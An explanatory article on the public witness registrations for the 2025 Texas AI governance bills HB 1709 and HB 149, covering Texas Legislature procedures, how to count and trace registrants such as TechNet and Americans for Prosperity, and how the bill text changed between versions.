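# Witness registrations on the 2025 Texas Responsible AI Governance Act bills, HB 1709 and HB 149

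## The two bills and how a name enters a Texas witness list

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative from Southlake, wrote two bills titled the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) for the Texas Legislature's 2025 session. The first, HB 1709, died in committee, and the second, HB 149, became law. When a legislative committee holds a public hearing on a bill, people and organizations can record a position on it, and the legislature publishes their names in a witness list on its website, Texas Legislature Online.

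HB 149 has two witness lists, one from a House committee and one from a Senate committee. HB 1709, the earlier and stricter bill, appears to have none, because no committee seems to have held a hearing on it. Readers will need other records to find out which companies and advocacy groups opposed it.

### The two bills

Capriglione filed HB 1709 on 23 December 2024. The filed text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709*, centered on "high-risk" AI systems, those that were a substantial factor in a "consequential decision". Such a decision had a material or legal effect on a consumer's access to things such as jobs, housing, insurance, financial services or health care. A system was a substantial factor if its output was likely to change the outcome and weighed more than anything else in the decision. Developers had to take reasonable care against discrimination and give each business that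 deployed their system a written report on the system's limits and risks. The deploying business had to complete an impact assessment every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification. Small businesses were exempt.

HB 149, which Capriglione filed on 14 March 2025, was narrower and mostly prohibited particular uses of AI. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*, written after both chambers had passed the bill, described bans on AI tools designed to incite self-harm, violence or crime, and on "social scores" assigned by government agencies. Agencies would also have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. The attorney general would enforce the law, and companies could test products in a "sandbox" with some state rules lifted.

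The bill's path, as LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025) records it, was this:

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | Filed, and referred to the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency | |
| 26 March | House committee takes testimony | |
| 2 April | House committee adopts a substitute and reports the bill | |
| 23 April | House passes the bill | 146–3 |
| 1 May | Senate Committee on Business and Commerce takes testimony | |
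| 20 May | Senate committee votes on the bill, which it reports with its own substitute the next day | |
| 23 May | Senate passes the bill with amendments | 31–0 |
| 30 May | House concurs in the Senate's changes | 121–17 |
| 22 June | Governor signs the bill | |
| 1 January 2026 | Law takes effect | |

Some accounts may give the House vote as 137–10. That was the preliminary vote of 22 April, a day before final passage.

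Both committees took testimony before adopting a committee substitute, which replaces the full text of a bill. The House witnesses of 26 March registered on the bill as Capriglione filed it, and the Senate witnesses of 1 May registered on the engrossed version, the bill as the House had passed it, so neither list records positions on the final law.

### Why HB 1709 has no list

HB 1709 and HB 149 both went to the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency on 14 March 2025. That referral is the last action listed for HB 1709 in *TX HB1709* (2024), a page from the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The service marks HB 1709 as dead on 2 June, when the session ended.

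HB 1709 did reach a House committee, according to the definition in *Guide for Committee Chairs* (Carter and Brady, 2023), a manual by the House's parliamentarians for the previous legislature. Under that definition, a committee has possession of a bill once the House has referred it and posted the referral list. GovTech, which covers government technology, counted HB 1709 among the committee's bills and wrote that it "remains in committee". The Texas Tribune reported that the bill "never made it to a House committee", which is correct if it means that the committee never took the bill up.

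A referred bill gets a witness list only if it has a hearing, and the committee's chair decides which bills to schedule. Capriglione, who authored both bills, chaired the committee, according to its minutes of 19 March, so he controlled which of them got a hearing. HB 149 got one twelve days after its referral.

Two further records fit this account. The Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2025), which covers the committee's whole meeting of 26 March, has entries for HB 149 and eleven other matters but none for HB 1709. BillTrack50 links only to the introduced version of HB 1709, and a bill that had come out of committee would have a second version. However, BillTrack50 is a secondary source, and it gives 31 December 1969 as the date the bill entered committee, evidently a placeholder for a missing value. The official bill history on Texas Legislature Online is the record to cite.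 The history for HB 149 has the entry "Testimony taken/registration(s) recorded in committee" for 26 March, and a hearing on HB 1709 should have left a similar entry.

A missing list would be weak evidence on its own. Under Rule 4, Section 32 of the House rules, the list for a single bill is part of the committee's report on that bill. If a committee hears a bill and never reports it, the names may appear only on the list for the whole meeting.

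### Registering in the House

House committees take testimony at public hearings and, during a regular session, must post notice at least five calendar days ahead. Rule 4 of the Texas House of Representatives' *Rules of the House of Representatives of the Texas Legislature* (2025) sets the procedure for witnesses, chiefly in Sections 18 and 20.

A witness first has to go to the Capitol in Austin. The Texas House of Representatives' *About Witness Registration* directs people to touch-screen kiosks in the Capitol Extension, or to a registration site that they can open on their own device over the building's Public-Capitol wireless network. People can create a profile from home to save typing, but they must still register on site for a specific bill.

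Advocacy groups differ on when to register. Equality Texas' *Testify at the Capitol* says registration opens one hour before the hearing, whereas the Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops' *Register support for bills being heard today* (2025) told supporters they had to register during the hearing. Either way, the window is short, and an organization with nobody in the building that day would normally miss it. The main exception is witnesses the committee invites to testify by video, who must still file the form first. Texas residents can send the House comments online, as the Conference's *How to testify* explains, but commenting does not register them as witnesses.

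The form itself is a sworn statement. Under Section 20 it must show at least:

- the committee or subcommittee;
- the person's name, address and telephone number;
- the person, firm, corporation, class or group that he or she represents;
- the person's business, profession or occupation, if he or she represents nobody else;
- the matter before the committee, and whether the person is for, against or neutral on it.

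Very little of this is made public. The Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2025) for HB 149 gives each person's name followed by the represented party in parentheses, with "Self" for people who represented themselves. The entries are grouped under the headings For, Against and On. "On" corresponds to "neutral" on the form and "without taking a position" in the rules, but a witness who registers On can still use the allotted time to ask for changes to the bill. A heading appears only if somebody is listed under it, so a missing "Against" means that nobody on that part of the list registered against the bill.

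The chair may not let anyone address the committee until that person has filed the statement, and must mark on the statement whether the person was recognized to speak. Witnesses testify under oath. The names then go into an attachment to the committee's minutes. Under Section 18(b), the attachment separates people the chair recognized from people who filed a statement but did not speak "because of the person's departure or other reason".

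"Registering, but not testifying" covers two groups. The League of Women Voters of Texas' *Testify At the Texas Capitol* notes that people can use the House system to register a position without intending to speak. Others sign up to testify, wait for hours and go home without speaking. The list doesn't distinguish between the groups, so it would be a mistake to treat everyone in that part as a supporter or observer who had nothing to say.

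The list is also more reliable for people who testified than for people who registered but did not speak. A point of order is a formal objection that the House has broken its own rules, and a successful one can hold up or even kill a bill, so committee staff have a strong reason to get paperwork right. But under Section 18(b), nobody can raise a point of order because the minutes leave out a person who registered and did not speak, and Section 32 has the same exemption for the committee report. Neither exemption covers people who testified. (Even there, Rule 1 lets the speaker overrule an objection about committee paperwork if the error misled nobody and the purpose of the rule was substantially met.) An organization's absence from the House list is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody testified on its behalf, but weaker evidence that nobody registered on its behalf.

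Mistakes in the minutes tend to stay there. The committee must file the minutes within three days, and after that only the chair, authorized by a majority of the committee, can direct a correction. The House list on HB 149 still gives one state agency's name in three forms, one of them misspelled, so a text search for the correct name will miss an entry.

Witness lists omit some people who took part. The rules exclude members of the legislature, which is why Capriglione is absent from the list on his own bill. Carter and Brady add that resource witnesses (people on hand to answer the committee's questions) did not have to complete the form under 2023 practice.

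### Registering in the Senate

The Texas Senate's *S.R. No. 2* (2025) carried over the previous legislature's rules for the 2025 session, changing only the rule that names the standing committees. The 2015 edition of the Texas Senate's *Senate Rules* gives a rough idea of the procedure, though later legislatures may have amended it. In that edition, Rule 11.18 barred a committee from reporting any bill that had not had an open public hearing, and required everyone who appeared to swear or affirm that their testimony was true. Registered lobbyists who spoke for a client were asked to hand in a written statement "when possible". Unlike Section 20 of the House's Rule 4, the rule did not specify what a registration form must contain. Rule 11.11 made the committee's records public and gave the clerk seven days to file the minutes.

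Guides for the public differ on how people register. IDRA's January 2025 infographic, *How to Testify before the Texas Legislature*, describes a paper form in the Senate and electronic kiosks in the House. The League of Women Voters of Texas says most Senate committees use touch-screen kiosks, though some may still use paper cards. The Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops was already sending supporters to Senate kiosks and a Senate registration site on 1 April 2025, a month before the hearing on HB 149, so witnesses on that bill could probably register electronically.

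The League also lists four choices for a Senate witness: for, against, neutral and "resource only". The Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2025) for HB 149 has no heading for resource witnesses, so some of the people it lists as On, particularly state agency staff, may have registered to answer questions.

In other respects the Senate list is more informative. It gives each person's city and, for some, a job title, which makes it easier to tell an organization's chief executive from a member of its legislative staff. It also shows which speakers handed in written testimony, and it has a separate part, "Providing written testimony", for people who sent a text but did not speak. The House list on HB 149 has no such part, so any comparison of the two chambers' totals depends on whether these people are counted.

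### Finding the records

All the official records are on Texas Legislature Online. The site covers many sessions, and the legislature met again in special session later in 2025, so the first step is to select the 89th Legislature's regular session, abbreviated 89R.

The list for a single bill is the easiest to use. Its file name consists of the bill number, padded with zeros to five digits, and a letter for the stage of the bill. The House list on HB 149 is HB00149H and the Senate list is HB00149S, and the site offers each as a web page and as a PDF with the same entries. The letters come from the versions of the bill:

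| Letter | Version |
|---|---|
| I | Introduced (the bill as filed) |
| H | House committee report |
| E | Engrossed (as the House passed it) |
| S | Senate committee report |
| F | Enrolled (as both chambers finally passed it) |

The site gives the witness list the same file name as the bill's text, analysis and fiscal note but keeps them in different folders, so a search for HB00149H may bring up the text of the House substitute instead of the witness list. The final letter refers to the committee's report, so readers could think the witnesses were responding to the substitute, but they registered a week before the House committee adopted it. The date at the top of the list is the one to rely on. A House list for HB 1709, if one existed, would be HB01709H.

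The witness list for a whole meeting covers every bill the committee heard that day. Texas Legislature Online's *Senate Committee Meetings* page lets readers find these lists, along with the minutes, by date or by committee. Readers can check meeting lists to see whether a bill had a hearing that never led to a report. Counting from them takes more care, because the same people often register on several bills and a heading can repeat when a bill's entries run onto a new page. On the 26 March list, for example, the second "On" heading under the people who registered on HB 149 without testifying continues the group from the previous page.

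The minutes give the chair's account of the meeting, including who was present and how members voted. For example, the minutes of the same committee's 19 March meeting (Texas House of Representatives, 2025) give the dates the committee posted and revised its notice, and record that Capriglione called the meeting to order at 1:06 p.m. A meeting's minutes and witness list share a file code, so a reader who has one can find the other. Senate committees also attach their witness lists to the minutes.

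## Who registered on HB 149 in the House and in the Senate

The two witness lists on HB 149 have 29 entries in total. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List HB 149* (2025) for the House hearing of 26 March has 15 entries, with five For, one Against and nine On. Seven of those people testified. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List HB 149* (2025) for the Senate hearing of 1 May has 14 entries, with four For, none Against and ten On. Six people testified, and one sent only written testimony.

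In the table below, "registered" means the person recorded a position but did not testify, and a dash means nobody registered on behalf of the organization.

| Organization | What it is | House, 26 March | Senate, 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Public Policy Foundation | Conservative think tank | For, testified (David Dunmoyer) | For, testified (Dunmoyer) |
| Cicero Action | Policy advocacy group | For, testified (Tanner Jones) | – |
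| City of Dallas | City government | For, registered (Clifford Sparks) | – |
| City of San Antonio | City government | – | For, registered (Christine Wright) |
| American Adjuster Association | Insurance adjusters' group | – | For, registered (John Wood) |
| Americans for Prosperity | Limited-government advocacy group | Against, testified (James Czerniawski) | On, registered (Samuel Sheetz) |
| Texas Association of Business | Statewide business association | On, testified (Glenn Hamer) | On, testified and sent text (Hamer) |
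| TechNet | Technology trade association | On, testified (Renzo Soto) | On, testified (Soto) |
| Insurance Council of Texas | Insurers' trade association | On, testified (Albert Betts) | – |
| Texas Appleseed | Public-interest law group | – | On, testified (Ann Baddour) |
| Clearview AI | Facial recognition company | – | On, testified (Petrus Wassdorf) |
| Dallas Regional Chamber | Local business association | On, registered (Rebekah Chenelle) | – |
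| Texas e-Health Alliance | Health technology trade association | On, registered (Nora Cox) | On, written testimony only (Cox) |
| The LIBRE Initiative | Limited-government advocacy group | – | On, registered (Jorge Martinez) |
| Department of Information Resources | State technology agency | On, registered (Amanda Crawford, Jennie Hoelscher, John Hoffman) | On, registered (Hoelscher, Hoffman) |
| Office of the Attorney General | State agency | – | On, registered (Esther Chavez) |
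| Private individuals | | One For, testified; one For and one On, registered | One For, testified and sent text |

The House committee's second meeting on the bill, on 2 April, added no names. The Texas Legislature's *Summary of Committee Action HB 149* (2025) lists testimony and registrations only for 26 March.

### Counting entries, people and organizations

Six people appear on both lists: Dunmoyer, Hamer, Soto, Cox, Hoelscher and Hoffman. Together, the lists name 23 different people. Four represented only themselves, and the other 19 represented 16 organizations. The Department of Information Resources (DIR) sent three people, Americans for Prosperity sent two, and the other organizations sent one each.

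The House list has ten organizations and the Senate list has twelve. Six are on both lists, so there are 16 organizations in total.

| | House | Senate | Sum | Counting each once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries For | 5 | 4 | 9 | 8 people |
| Entries Against | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 person |
| Entries On | 9 | 10 | 19 | 14 people |
| All entries | 15 | 14 | 29 | 23 people |
| Entries for people who testified | 7 | 6 | 13 | 10 people |
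| Organizations | 10 | 12 | 22 | 16 organizations |

The registrations name 16 organizations, but counting each different label separately would give 20. Three of the extra four come from the Department of Information Resources (DIR), whose five entries use four versions of its name: "Department of Information Resources", "Department of Informatin Resources", "Texas Department of Information Resources" and "Texas DIR". The other comes from Americans for Prosperity, which appears under its own name in the House and as "Self; Americans for Prosperity" in the Senate.

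The agency's label can change even for the same person, so fixing the typo isn't enough. Hoffman, DIR's chief technology officer, is listed under one version of the agency's name on the House list and another on the Senate list. He also registered on SB 1964, a 2025 bill on how government bodies use AI. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List SB 1964* (2025) for the Senate hearing has "Dept of Information Resources", a fifth version, and its *Witness List SB 1964* (2025) for the House hearing has the full name without "Texas". Searching for its staff by surname is therefore a safer way to trace the agency across several bills.

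Seven entries contain the word "Self", but only four belong to private individuals. The other three belong to Wood, Martinez and Sheetz, Senate witnesses who each listed both themselves and a group. Treating all seven as private individuals would leave the American Adjuster Association and the LIBRE Initiative out of the count and hide Americans for Prosperity's change of position.

Neither the House list nor the Senate list has anyone registered more than once on HB 149. Some other bills do have repeat entries. For example, the Texas House of Representatives list for the whole meeting of 26 March has a witness who registered on HB 2768 four times, for four organizations.

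### Supporters, opponents and companies

The Texas Public Policy Foundation was the only organization to register For in both chambers, and Dunmoyer testified each time. Four other organizations registered For once each, and of these only Cicero Action testified. Three of the four private individuals also registered For.

Americans for Prosperity was the only registered opponent. Czerniawski testified against the bill in the House. Five weeks later, Sheetz registered On for the same group in the Senate and did not testify. By then the House had replaced the text that Czerniawski opposed. A count by person misses the group's change in position because neither man appears on both lists. The lists don't give reasons, so they cannot show whether the group dropped its opposition because of the new text or just gave up fighting the bill.

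The Texas Association of Business and TechNet each registered On in both chambers and sent the same witness both times. Only Hamer, Soto and Dunmoyer testified at both hearings.

Clearview AI was the only company of any kind on either list. Its witness, Wassdorf, was probably a hired representative with several clients. The Senate committee's list for the whole meeting of 1 May shows him registering For one bill on behalf of the City of Denton and testifying For another on behalf of a group called SE Legacy.

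No large AI developer registered on HB 149 under its own name, though large technology companies did register on other bills that spring. An X Corp. representative registered For SB 2420, a bill on app stores, according to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List SB 2420* (2025). The Senate State Affairs Committee's list of 15 May lists Meta as Against HB 186, which would have kept minors off social media. The technology trade associations NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association testified against both bills but did not register on HB 149.

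HB 186 also drew far more registrations from the public. Its entries fill more than nine pages and are mostly from private individuals registering Against, while each list on HB 149 fits on one page.

### What registering "On" signaled

Nineteen of the 29 entries are "On", so any account of opinion on the bill depends on how one interprets "On". The lists for other bills can be used to test whether the organizations registered "On" out of habit.

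Six of the 19 On entries belong to staff of two state agencies, DIR and the attorney general's office, none of whom testified. Every state agency that registered on any bill at the two meetings, on 26 March and 1 May, registered On. DIR staff did so even on HB 1500, which the House Research Organization (2025), the House's research office, summarized as continuing DIR itself. DIR was unlikely to be indifferent to that bill, so its On entries don't show what it thought of HB 149.

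State law helps explain state agencies' habit of registering On. *Tex. Gov't Code Section 556.006*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars them from spending appropriated money to try to influence whether a bill passes, though their staff may provide information. The rule may not require agencies to register On. The Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. H-566* (1975) concluded that, under a similar restriction in the state budget, an agency could support or oppose a bill that affected its own duties, even during working hours. The rule doesn't cover cities, and Dallas and San Antonio both registered For.

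Without the agencies, 13 On entries remain, from ten people. TechNet offers the best test among them because it registered on so many bills. The lists for six of that session's bills include nine registrations for it, all by Soto:

| Date | Chamber | Bill | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | House | HB 1500, continuing DIR | For, registered |
| 26 March | House | HB 2818, creating an AI division in DIR | For, testified |
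| 26 March | House | HB 149 | On, testified |
| 31 March | Senate | SB 2420, on app stores | Against, registered |
| 3 April | Senate | SB 1964, on government use of AI | On, testified |
| 1 May | Senate | HB 149 | On, testified |
| 7 May | House | SB 1964 | On, testified |
| 15 May | Senate | HB 186, on minors and social media | Against, written testimony only |
| 20 May | Senate | HB 2818 | For, registered |

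TechNet was not neutral by default, since within six days it registered For two bills, On one and Against another. It was also willing to take a position on an AI bill by Capriglione, and supported his HB 2818 at both hearings. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List HB 2818* (2025) records its support at the second. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* describes the bill as setting up a division to work with private vendors and help agencies modernize old systems with generative AI.

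In these lists, TechNet registered On for only HB 149 and SB 1964, the two bills that set rules for the use of AI. It may have expected some regulation to pass and wanted to influence the wording. TechNet was willing to oppose bills openly, as it did with SB 2420 and HB 186, so its On registrations should not be counted as hidden opposition without other evidence.

There is less evidence about the other groups. The Texas Association of Business registered For HB 1500 and HB 2768 on the day of the House hearing, and For HB 12 on the day of the Senate hearing. The Dallas Regional Chamber registered For HB 2768 on the same day it registered On HB 149. In the Senate, Americans for Prosperity and the LIBRE Initiative registered For HB 12, and Texas Appleseed registered For SB 229. All five groups were thus willing to register support for a bill, but did not do so for HB 149. Only Americans for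 Prosperity, which had opposed HB 149 in the House, registered Against anything on these lists, so it is harder to tell whether On was a polite form of opposition.

The Insurance Council of Texas, the Texas e-Health Alliance and Clearview AI registered on nothing else at these two meetings, so the lists contain no other positions of theirs to compare. Clearview AI's witness also registered positions for other clients, but those are not evidence of the company's own views.

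### When the committees heard the bill

The House meeting list sorts bills by number, so HB 149 appears ahead of the ten others, but the committee heard it last. According to the minutes published by the Texas Legislature (2025), Capriglione called the meeting to order at 11:50 a.m., and HB 149 was the eleventh bill laid out. The committee then took testimony on inefficiency in state services and adjourned at 8:24 p.m. The minutes don't give a time for HB 149. The official video should show when it was heard, since the League of Women Voters of Texas notes that people can watch House committee testimony afterwards on Texas Legislature Online.

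The wait may have cost the bill some speakers. Eight people registered without testifying, but most of them had probably never planned to speak:

- Three were DIR staff.
- Cox did not speak in the Senate either.
- Chenelle had also registered without testifying on HB 2768, two bills earlier.
- One of the two private individuals had registered on two of the day's first three bills without testifying on those.

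The City of Dallas's representative and one private individual are therefore the most likely to have given up waiting. Anyone who left before registering would not appear on the list.

HB 149 still had the most speakers of any bill that day, with seven, followed by HB 2768 with three. The discussion of state services, held even later in the meeting, had 13 speakers, though the committee may have invited some of them.

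The Senate hearing on HB 149 was much shorter. The Texas Legislature's *Minutes* (2025) show that the committee took up the bill at 12:45 p.m. and heard three more before it recessed at 1:33 p.m., so the six witnesses on HB 149 had only part of those 48 minutes. Charles Schwertner, the bill's Senate sponsor, chaired the committee, as Capriglione did in the House. Each had a colleague preside while he presented the bill.

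## What the registered groups asked for and what the bill's text did

A registration records a position on the bill as it stood on one day. HB 149 changed a good deal between the House hearing and final passage, so a group that registered For may have supported provisions that never became law, and lawmakers may have resolved the concerns of a group that registered On. To learn what a group wanted and whether it got it, readers have to compare the group's own statements with each version of the bill.

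### The versions of HB 149

The filed bill is Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*. The House committee replaced it with a substitute, Capriglione and Bhojani's *Texas House Bill HB149* (2025). The House amended the substitute twice on the floor and passed the engrossed bill, Capriglione, Button and colleagues' *H.B. No. 149*. The Senate committee adopted another substitute, Capriglione and Campbell's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149* (2025), and the full Senate added three amendments. The House accepted the Senate's changes, and the enrolled law is the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*.

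| Text | Date in 2025 | Main changes | Who registered on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed bill | 14 March | | House witnesses, 26 March |
| House committee substitute | 2 April | Exempts insurers from the discrimination section; drops a consumer's right to appeal harmful AI decisions | Nobody |
| Two House floor amendments | 22 and 23 April | Replace the political-viewpoint section; ban AI systems that imitate children in sexual conversations | Nobody |
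| Engrossed bill | 23 April | Combines the House substitute and floor amendments | Senate witnesses, 1 May |
| Senate committee substitute | 21 May | Redefines "artificial intelligence system"; adds an emergency rule for health-care disclosures, new biometric exceptions and a provision for banks | Nobody |
| Three Senate floor amendments | 23 May | Limit the constitutional-rights section; define "governmental entity"; excuse state agencies from duties that the legislature has not funded | Nobody |
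| Enrolled law | 30 May (final vote) | Combines the Senate substitute and floor amendments | Nobody |

The City of San Antonio registered For on 1 May. Three weeks later, the Senate added a definition of "governmental entity" that includes units of political subdivisions, which made it explicit that the bans on social scoring and on some biometric identification apply to city departments. The city's registration therefore doesn't show whether it objected to that change. In the House, Cicero Action and the City of Dallas registered For a text that restricted content moderation on social media and let consumers appeal harmful decisions made by AI, neither of which is in the law.

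LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) links to every version of the bill and all five floor amendments. It dates the House substitute 10 April, eight days after the committee adopted it, so a document's listed date may differ from the date of the decision.

Matching provisions by heading is safer than matching them by section number, because the House substitute moved the filed bill's sandbox program from Chapter 552 to Chapter 553. As a result, Section 552.102 covers sandbox reports in the filed bill but the attorney general's complaint website in the enrolled law.

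Official summaries help readers find changes but omit some of them. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of the House substitute ends with a long comparison to the filed bill, but its list of changes to the disclosure rules omits new wording on health-care forms. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of the Senate substitute omits the provision for banks. It also uses the House's wording for the rule on child-imitating chatbots, which covers any system "capable of" such conversations, although the Senate substitute covers only systems that engage in them.

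### The reasons groups gave

In written testimony for the House hearing, Americans for Prosperity, the only registered opponent, asked the committee to oppose HB 149 "in its current form", mainly because of Section 551.056, on political viewpoint discrimination (Czerniawski, 2025). The group also applauded Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" since HB 1709 and for focusing on the government's own use of AI.

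That section barred anyone from developing or deploying AI in a way that intentionally discriminated by political viewpoint. It also barred online services from using AI to block, demonetize or otherwise discriminate against users because of their political speech. Czerniawski argued that the section treated political viewpoint as a protected class, which would expand discrimination law and infringe companies' own First Amendment rights.

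He also expected the moderation rule to lose in court. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about state social media laws, the Supreme Court had recognized that platforms are entitled to editorial discretion. Czerniawski thought Texas would spend taxpayers' money defending a rule that contradicted that decision. However, the filed section required courts to read it consistently with the Constitution and with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms' moderation decisions. His testimony did not discuss this requirement, which might have saved part of the section by narrowing it.

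Czerniawski sympathized with the worry behind the section, but he thought the real problem was government pressure on platforms, which he wanted lawmakers to address in a separate bill. For AI policy, he preferred Utah's sandbox program and the "right to compute" proposals in New Hampshire and Montana. HB 149 also had a sandbox, so the group's Against entry does not necessarily mean it opposed everything in the bill.

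The Texas Public Policy Foundation posted a video of its House testimony, *TPPF’s David Dunmoyer Testifies in support of HB 149* (2025). The caption includes Dunmoyer's support for the bill but not his reasons, which have to come from the recording.

The same is true of TechNet, the Texas Association of Business, the Insurance Council of Texas, Cicero Action, Texas Appleseed and Clearview AI. The witness lists show that they testified, but not what they asked for. Their requests could be checked in the hearing videos and in the written text that Hamer gave the Senate committee for the Texas Association of Business. Without those records, one can't assume that a group requested a change just because the change suited it.

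### The Texas e-Health Alliance's requests

The Texas e-Health Alliance is the easiest registered group to follow, because it put its requests in writing and tied them to particular sections. For the House hearing, its chief executive, Nora Cox, submitted an online comment, which appears in the Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025). Cox described the Alliance's position on the bill "as it currently appears" as neutral and thought the bill was "evolving in a positive direction". She then raised three points:

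| Request | Filed bill | Engrossed bill | Enrolled law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define "government agency", to settle whether public hospitals are covered | No definition | No definition | Defines "governmental entity" but not "governmental agency" | Partly met |
| Let a patient's personal representative receive health-care disclosures, and allow for emergencies | Providers may use "entry waiver forms" | Providers may use forms that the patient signs at the start of service | Patient or representative must receive the disclosure by the first day of service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | Met |
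| Explain why sandbox participants must report every quarter | Quarterly reports | Quarterly reports | Quarterly reports | Not met in the text |

The Alliance proposed a definition of "government agency" that covered state agencies in the executive branch, public universities and the state's higher courts, but not local governments. It would therefore have excluded hospitals run by local bodies. Neither committee substitute defined the term, but the Senate added a definition on the floor. Unlike the Alliance's, it includes local governments and excludes universities, but it does exclude hospital districts, the local bodies that run many of the state's public hospitals.

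That exclusion is limited because it applies only to the term "governmental entity". The sections on social scoring and biometric data use that term, but the duty to tell consumers that they are dealing with AI falls on a "governmental agency", which the chapter leaves undefined. A hospital district can therefore be confident that the social-scoring ban does not cover it, but less confident about the disclosure duty. A public hospital that belongs to a city or county rather than a district has no express exclusion. The definition therefore helps some public hospitals but does not answer the Alliance's question.

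The Alliance objected that the health-care disclosure section used the term "entry waiver forms", which providers don't commonly use, and made no allowance for emergencies or for patients, such as children, who need someone to act for them. The House substitute fixed only the terminology. The Senate substitute added both allowances after the 1 May hearing, for which Cox had sent written testimony. The law leaves out the Alliance's suggestion that providers could combine the AI disclosure with their privacy notices, though the section doesn't forbid it.

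The law may also impose a disclosure duty that the Alliance had not requested. The group's proposed wording set a deadline for "any disclosure required by this chapter", and the chapter required disclosures only from government agencies. The law instead directs "the provider of the service or treatment" to make the disclosure whenever AI is used in relation to care. This could be read as extending the duty to private doctors and hospitals, or as only setting the timing for providers that belong to a government agency.

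Cox asked about the sandbox reports, wanting to "better understand the need" for quarterly reporting when a company could stay in the program for up to 36 months, long enough for twelve reports. The law keeps both the quarterly schedule and the 36-month limit. Capriglione's staff could have explained the schedule to the Alliance privately, which would have satisfied the request without changing the bill's text.

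### Insurance, biometrics and political viewpoint

Readers should check whether a provision was already in the filed bill before crediting anyone with a change. For example, the filed bill let the attorney general demand "high level" descriptions of an AI system under investigation. The House substitute removed the words "high level", and the Senate substitute restored them for most items. A reader who compared only the engrossed bill with the Senate substitute would mistake the restored wording for a new concession to AI companies.

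The filed bill banned AI systems intended to discriminate unlawfully and made no exception for insurers. The House substitute added an exemption for insurance companies already subject to laws on unfair discrimination or unfair practices, and for the developers of the AI systems they use. It also specified that the bill gave no agency other than the Department of Insurance power to regulate the insurance business. Both provisions became law.

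The Insurance Council of Texas testified "On" the bill a week before the committee adopted the exemption, but this is only weak evidence that its testimony produced the exemption, because an industry could evidently win favorable wording without registering. Banks got a similar provision in the Senate substitute, which treats a federally insured financial institution as complying with the discrimination section if it follows banking law, and no bank or banking association appears on either witness list.

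Capriglione's filed bill restricted government use of AI to identify people from biometric data or images gathered online. It also exempted AI training from the state's existing law on commercial use of biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face geometry, unless the purpose was to identify a specific person. The House substitute narrowed the government restriction by allowing identification with the person's consent.

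The Senate substitute left the government restriction alone and loosened the commercial rules in several ways:

- The engrossed bill specified that a person's image being available online does not amount to consent to capture that person's biometric identifiers. The Senate added an exception for images that the person made public.
- It exempted AI systems developed or deployed to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, identity theft, security incidents and other illegal activity.
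- It changed the test for the training exemption, which now depends on whether anyone uses the system to identify a specific individual, rather than on the purpose of the training.

Clearview AI, whose facial recognition service searches images collected from the internet, testified "On" the bill three weeks before the committee reported these changes. The exceptions for self-published images and criminal investigations could plausibly help such a company, but they could equally help banks, retailers and security firms. The witness list does not show whether Clearview AI asked for them. The training exemption cannot be a response to the company's Senate testimony, because the filed bill already contained an earlier version of it.

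Americans for Prosperity eventually got the outcome it wanted on the political-viewpoint section, but the House committee first kept the section and added an exception for speech that violates a developer's or deployer's published terms of service. That exception might have allowed much ordinary moderation, but the substitute also broadened part of the ban. The filed bill had prohibited services from blocking users "based on the user's political speech". The substitute replaced this with a ban on intentionally blocking "an individual", with no reference to politics.

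On 22 April the Texas House replaced the whole section with a short one that bars AI systems developed or deployed with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution. The new section does not mention political viewpoint or content moderation. A Senate amendment later added that the section creates no new constitutional rights. The provisions Czerniawski had opposed were therefore gone nine days before his organization registered "On" the bill in the Senate.

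### Why a match does not prove influence

NetChoice, which is on neither witness list, also relied on *Moody* in testimony it submitted to the House committee against HB 149. If the objection persuaded Capriglione to replace the viewpoint section, he could have heard it from NetChoice, Americans for Prosperity or his own lawyers.

The Texas e-Health Alliance's requests raise the same difficulty. Its proposed deadline for health-care disclosures resembles the federal deadline for privacy notices, which any health-care group might have used as a model. An amendment to SB 1964, another AI bill that session, would have required public hospitals to put a standard AI notice in their patient consent forms. Somebody working on that bill could have suggested excluding hospital districts from HB 149.

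Cox commented that a committee substitute was already in development on the day of the House hearing, so some of the changes the committee adopted on 2 April may predate the testimony that seems to have prompted them.

Both official analyses mention in general terms that witnesses raised concerns about privacy, bias and mistaken decisions, but neither attributes any change to a particular group.

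A statement by a sponsor would be much better evidence. Capriglione offered both House floor amendments and Schwertner offered all three in the Senate, so the recordings of the floor debates on 22 and 23 April and 23 May are worth checking for their explanations. Dated emails or drafts could also show that a sponsor's office received a group's wording before it appeared in the bill, which would be especially persuasive if the wording was unusual. The same records could show that a group persuaded lawmakers to leave a provision unchanged.

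## What the lists leave out and which other records fill the gaps

The witness lists on HB 149 do not cover the campaign against HB 1709 and its earlier draft, since neither the bill nor the draft seems to have had a hearing. They also omit groups that sent the House a comment but no witness, and lobbyists who spoke to lawmakers only in private. Letters, press reports, public comments and lobby filings fill some of these gaps.

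### The campaign against HB 1709

In late 2024, 24 people from think tanks and advocacy groups signed a letter to Texas lawmakers opposing TRAIGA. The full text is in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, and Texas Policy Research hosts a PDF. The letter is undated, but the PDF's file path points to December 2024. The signers wrote about "draft legislation" for an upcoming session, so they were probably responding to the draft that circulated before Capriglione filed HB 1709 on 23 December.

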